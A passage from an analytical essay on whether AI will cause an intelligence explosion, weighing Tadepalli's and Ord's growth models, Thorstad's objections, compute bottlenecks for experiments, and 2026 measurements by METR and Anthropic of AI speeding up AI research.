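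Neither can replace the other. If efficiency rises but capability doesn't, people still have to do the remaining tasks and hold everything up. If capability rises but efficiency doesn't, the same chips have to cover more tasks, each of which gets less attention. With unlimited efficiency, and AI able to do a share α of the tasks, research capacity can exceed that of the human staff alone by a factor of at most:

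(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

Here σ measures how well extra work on one task makes up for a shortage on another. If extra work cannot make up for a shortage at all, σ is zero, the formula becomes Amdahl's law, and the limit is twofold when AI does half the tasks. With the value Tadepalli uses, 0.61, the limit is about sixfold. It rises to about 370-fold when AI does 90% of the tasks, because people can all concentrate on the remaining tenth.

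Tadepalli then estimates from recent data how many times capability and efficiency each double, on suitable scales, when cumulative research doubles. An explosion requires both figures to exceed 1. His central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, and an explosion occurs in 49% of his simulations. That 49% mostly reflects uncertainty about the efficiency figure, which could plausibly be anywhere from 0.45 to 2.52. Published estimates of how fast efficiency is improving differ by a factor of ten. The share of simulations that produce an explosion rises from zero in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress to 85% in the fifth with the fastest.

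The AI Futures Model's results are similarly uncertain, though its method is different. With the settings preferred by Eli Lifland, one of its developers, the model gives a 38% chance that improvements in research taste alone would be enough to keep progress accelerating until it reached a physical limit.

### How long one round takes

In the growth equation, A improves continuously, but developers improve AI in rounds. Someone has to design a better system, train it and put it to work before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. He proves that if the generation time has a fixed minimum, A cannot reach infinity by any date, because only a finite number of rounds fit before that date and each adds a finite amount. For A to reach infinity, the rounds must get shorter quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time.

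If every round in the doubling argument must take at least three months, the first four rounds take as long as before, but each later one takes three months.

| Time from the start | Computing speed with no minimum | Computing speed with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 3.75 years | 16 times | 16 times |
| 4 years | Infinite | 32 times |
| 5 years | | 512 times |
| 10 years | | About 540 million times |

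Computer speed no longer becomes infinite, but computers still become 16 times as fast every year. Progress can also accelerate despite a minimum time per round if each round brings a larger improvement than the last. If A starts at 1 and each round adds the square of its current value, A goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than three million. At three months a round, this takes 15 months. Ord's result rules out the most extreme form of the forecast, but not others that would feel much the same to anyone living through them.

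Generation time, the time it takes to design an improved successor, depends on what is being improved. Ord estimates that it takes decades for today's most advanced chip-making machines and months for training methods. An AI can redesign the software that surrounds it, such as its tools and instructions, in seconds, but a fixed model that keeps rewriting its own instructions will probably soon run out of improvements. Ord thinks growth will most likely speed up while AI replaces human researchers, then settle into exponential growth at a much faster rate set by machine speed, and finally level off. He suggests that governments could require leading developers to report their generation times, which would be easier to interpret than most measures of intelligence.

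### Thorstad's case against rapid growth

The philosopher David Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence exists and that machines may approach the human level. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, he disputes the assumption that their intelligence will then grow fast enough for long enough to exceed ours by orders of magnitude. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence. Rapid growth often looks as if it will continue indefinitely, even when it is about to stop. World population had been growing faster than exponentially when a famous 1960 model predicted that it would become infinite in 2026.

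Thorstad's main argument is that ideas get harder to find. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s. By 2014, keeping chips improving at the same pace took about 18 times as much research effort as in 1971. He argues that replacing human researchers with artificial ones would not help, because the difficulty is in the problems themselves.

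Many defenders of rapid growth already include the rising difficulty of finding ideas in their models, as β, as Thorstad acknowledges. The outcome depends on whether the supply of researchers grows faster than that difficulty. His own example is fairly favorable to their view. If transistor counts doubled every two years, they doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort doubled about four times. Had each doubling of computing power also doubled the research workforce, as in Solomonoff's model, the workforce would have grown far faster than necessary. The comparison leaves out the rising cost of chip factories, and Tadepalli's estimate for AI software is much closer to the borderline. Still, growth need not slow just because ideas get harder to find.

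Bostrom's 2014 forecast is more vulnerable. He set the rate of improvement equal to the effort that goes into improving a system divided by the difficulty of improving it. He then let the effort rise in proportion to intelligence and the difficulty fall in the same proportion. This makes the rate of improvement proportional to the square of intelligence, so r is 2. In his illustration, intelligence doubles in seven and a half months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Bostrom justified the falling difficulty by saying that capacity had been doubling every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad seems right to reply that the effort had not been constant and that doubling hardware does not double intelligence.

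Thorstad also argues that performance rises much more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and the modelling of oil reservoirs, exponential increases in computation have brought at best steady gains. The number of transistors on a leading chip rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. A supporter of the scaling view can answer that a steady gain in chess rating is an exponential gain in the odds of winning, or that the supply of labour could grow explosively even if intelligence didn't grow. The answer about labour is better, but it supports only a forecast of vast numbers of competent researchers, not one of a mind as far beyond people as people are beyond mice.

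Thorstad also says that weaker economic claims about AI deserve serious consideration. He might therefore not object much to a forecast that AI will make research many times faster for several years.

Walsh's example of diminishing returns resembles the one from Chalmers. The gains halve with each generation, so a system can improve for ever without doubling its original intelligence. But shrinking gains do not always impose a ceiling. If they shrink as ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, their sum eventually exceeds any number. Ord therefore requires only that A grow without bound, not that each gain be larger than the last. Walsh chose halving to illustrate that a ceiling is possible, and nobody has shown that AI research follows that pattern.

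### Chips for experiments

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. A million brilliant artificial researchers at a company with no spare computers might have to wait a long time to run their experiments. How much this matters depends on how well research labour can replace experiments, for instance by predicting their results or choosing them better. Suppose that labour and experiments matter equally at first, and that labour then increases while the chips for experiments stay the same.

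| How well labour replaces experiments | Speed of progress with 10 times the labour | With 100 times the labour | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well | 4.3 times | 30 times | None |
| Moderately | 3.2 times | 10 times | None |
| Poorly | 1.8 times | 1.98 times | 2 times |

These rows use values of 2, 1 and 0.5 for what economists call the elasticity of substitution. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate its real value in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They found that labour could replace compute fairly easily in one analysis, but hardly at all in another that accounted for experiments on leading models growing with the models. The data were therefore compatible with both a large acceleration and almost none.

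People who expect a large acceleration can reply that researchers learn a lot from small experiments, and that more efficient software lets the same chips run more of them. This reply holds only for ideas that behave the same way in small models as in large ones. Tadepalli's model can't resolve this disagreement, because he counts only the compute that runs the artificial researchers and leaves out the compute their experiments need. If experiments are a serious constraint, his 49% is too high.

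### What the measurements of 2026 support

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the time horizons METR measures for AI models were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had a horizon of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour for the best model of March 2025. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who had tried the same tasks.

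METR's estimate of how quickly AI time horizons double is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Equal percentage increases in the time horizon may also represent unequal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and found that those taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

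Long horizons on tests also do not guarantee long horizons at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) takes the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time and compares projections of METR's results with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. The projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Models also remain weaker at work that calls for judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

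The time horizons therefore give limited support to the claim that ability extends above the human level, since models are surpassing skilled people at software work. But they are also slight evidence against a single scale of ability, because the models' judgement has not kept up with their coding.

METR also investigated whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR staff spent 11 weeks there, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains that METR measured progress with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave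 1.4.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration, was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it, and saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration in the next year. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster, according to a note on redactions in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

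*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger increase in research labour. Part of the earlier progress came from training compute, which AI has not sped up, so software must be improving two to three times as fast as before. If labour and experiments matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so labour must have risen four- to ninefold. Cotra raises this to about tenfold because the easy ideas are running out sooner. Anthropic's employees informally estimate that AI makes them about 12 times as productive. What Cotra calls a naive extrapolation of this acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year.

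Each step adds uncertainty. If the true acceleration was only 1.4-fold and software had supplied half of the earlier progress, software would be improving 1.8 times as fast as before. Labour would then have risen only about threefold, before accounting for ideas becoming harder to find. If labour replaced experiments as poorly as in the last row of the table, the rate of software progress could not have doubled without more chips for experiments. Cotra's figures are therefore evidence against a severe shortage of experiments only if METR's central estimate is about right.

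METR's assessment supports the claim that speed and efficiency raise intelligence, in the sense that more machine labour makes an index of ability rise faster. It doesn't show that running a given model faster makes it more intelligent. By using the index, it also assumes that ability can be measured on a single scale, so it cannot be evidence that such a scale exists.

*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate was based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. If Claude had done its share instantly and the other 74% had taken as long as before, the work overall would have gone only about 1.35 times as fast. A tenfold increase in labour would therefore require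 AI to greatly speed up the work led by people too.

This estimate somewhat supports the claim that greater ability brings power in the world, since the company gave its models more responsibility as they improved. But the models held that responsibility inside a software company that wanted them to have it, which is very different from having power over people who object.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that models from as early as July had passed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for accelerated progress, though it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Anthropic said on 10 November that it had met an acceleration threshold in its safety policy. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

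### How much of the scaling view a forecast needs

Someone who accepts only that AI makes work faster can keep an ordinary forecast and change just its dates. If AI research went ten times as fast from the end of 2026, the software progress expected by the end of 2036 would arrive by the end of 2027. A drug that still needed six years of trials would arrive only slightly sooner. People would eventually have made every discovery in this forecast anyway, but Ord thinks the faster pace could be dangerous enough by itself, because society would have a tenth of the time to respond to each new ability.

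A forecaster who expects AI's abilities to be superhuman but uneven needs a separate date for each one. Suppose a project, such as running an AI laboratory without people, needs five abilities, and each has an 80% chance of reaching the required level by 2030. The chance of having all five by then is only 33% if the abilities develop independently, but 80% if they always arrive together. Benchmark scores are strongly correlated, which is a reason to choose a figure well above 33%, but the missing ability may be one that benchmarks seldom test, such as judging which research is worth doing. In that case, the forecaster should watch that ability more closely than the average score.

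A forecast that superintelligence will arrive on a single date and soon bring enormous power makes sense only if four claims are true: intelligence can be measured on a single scale, faster and more efficient thinking moves a system up that scale, the scale extends far above human level, and a higher position on it brings proportionate power. Doubt about any of these claims should lower the forecast's probability. For example, a forecaster who accepted Tadepalli's 49% chance of an intelligence explosion, and saw a 50% chance that proportionate power would follow, would put the chance of both at about 25%.
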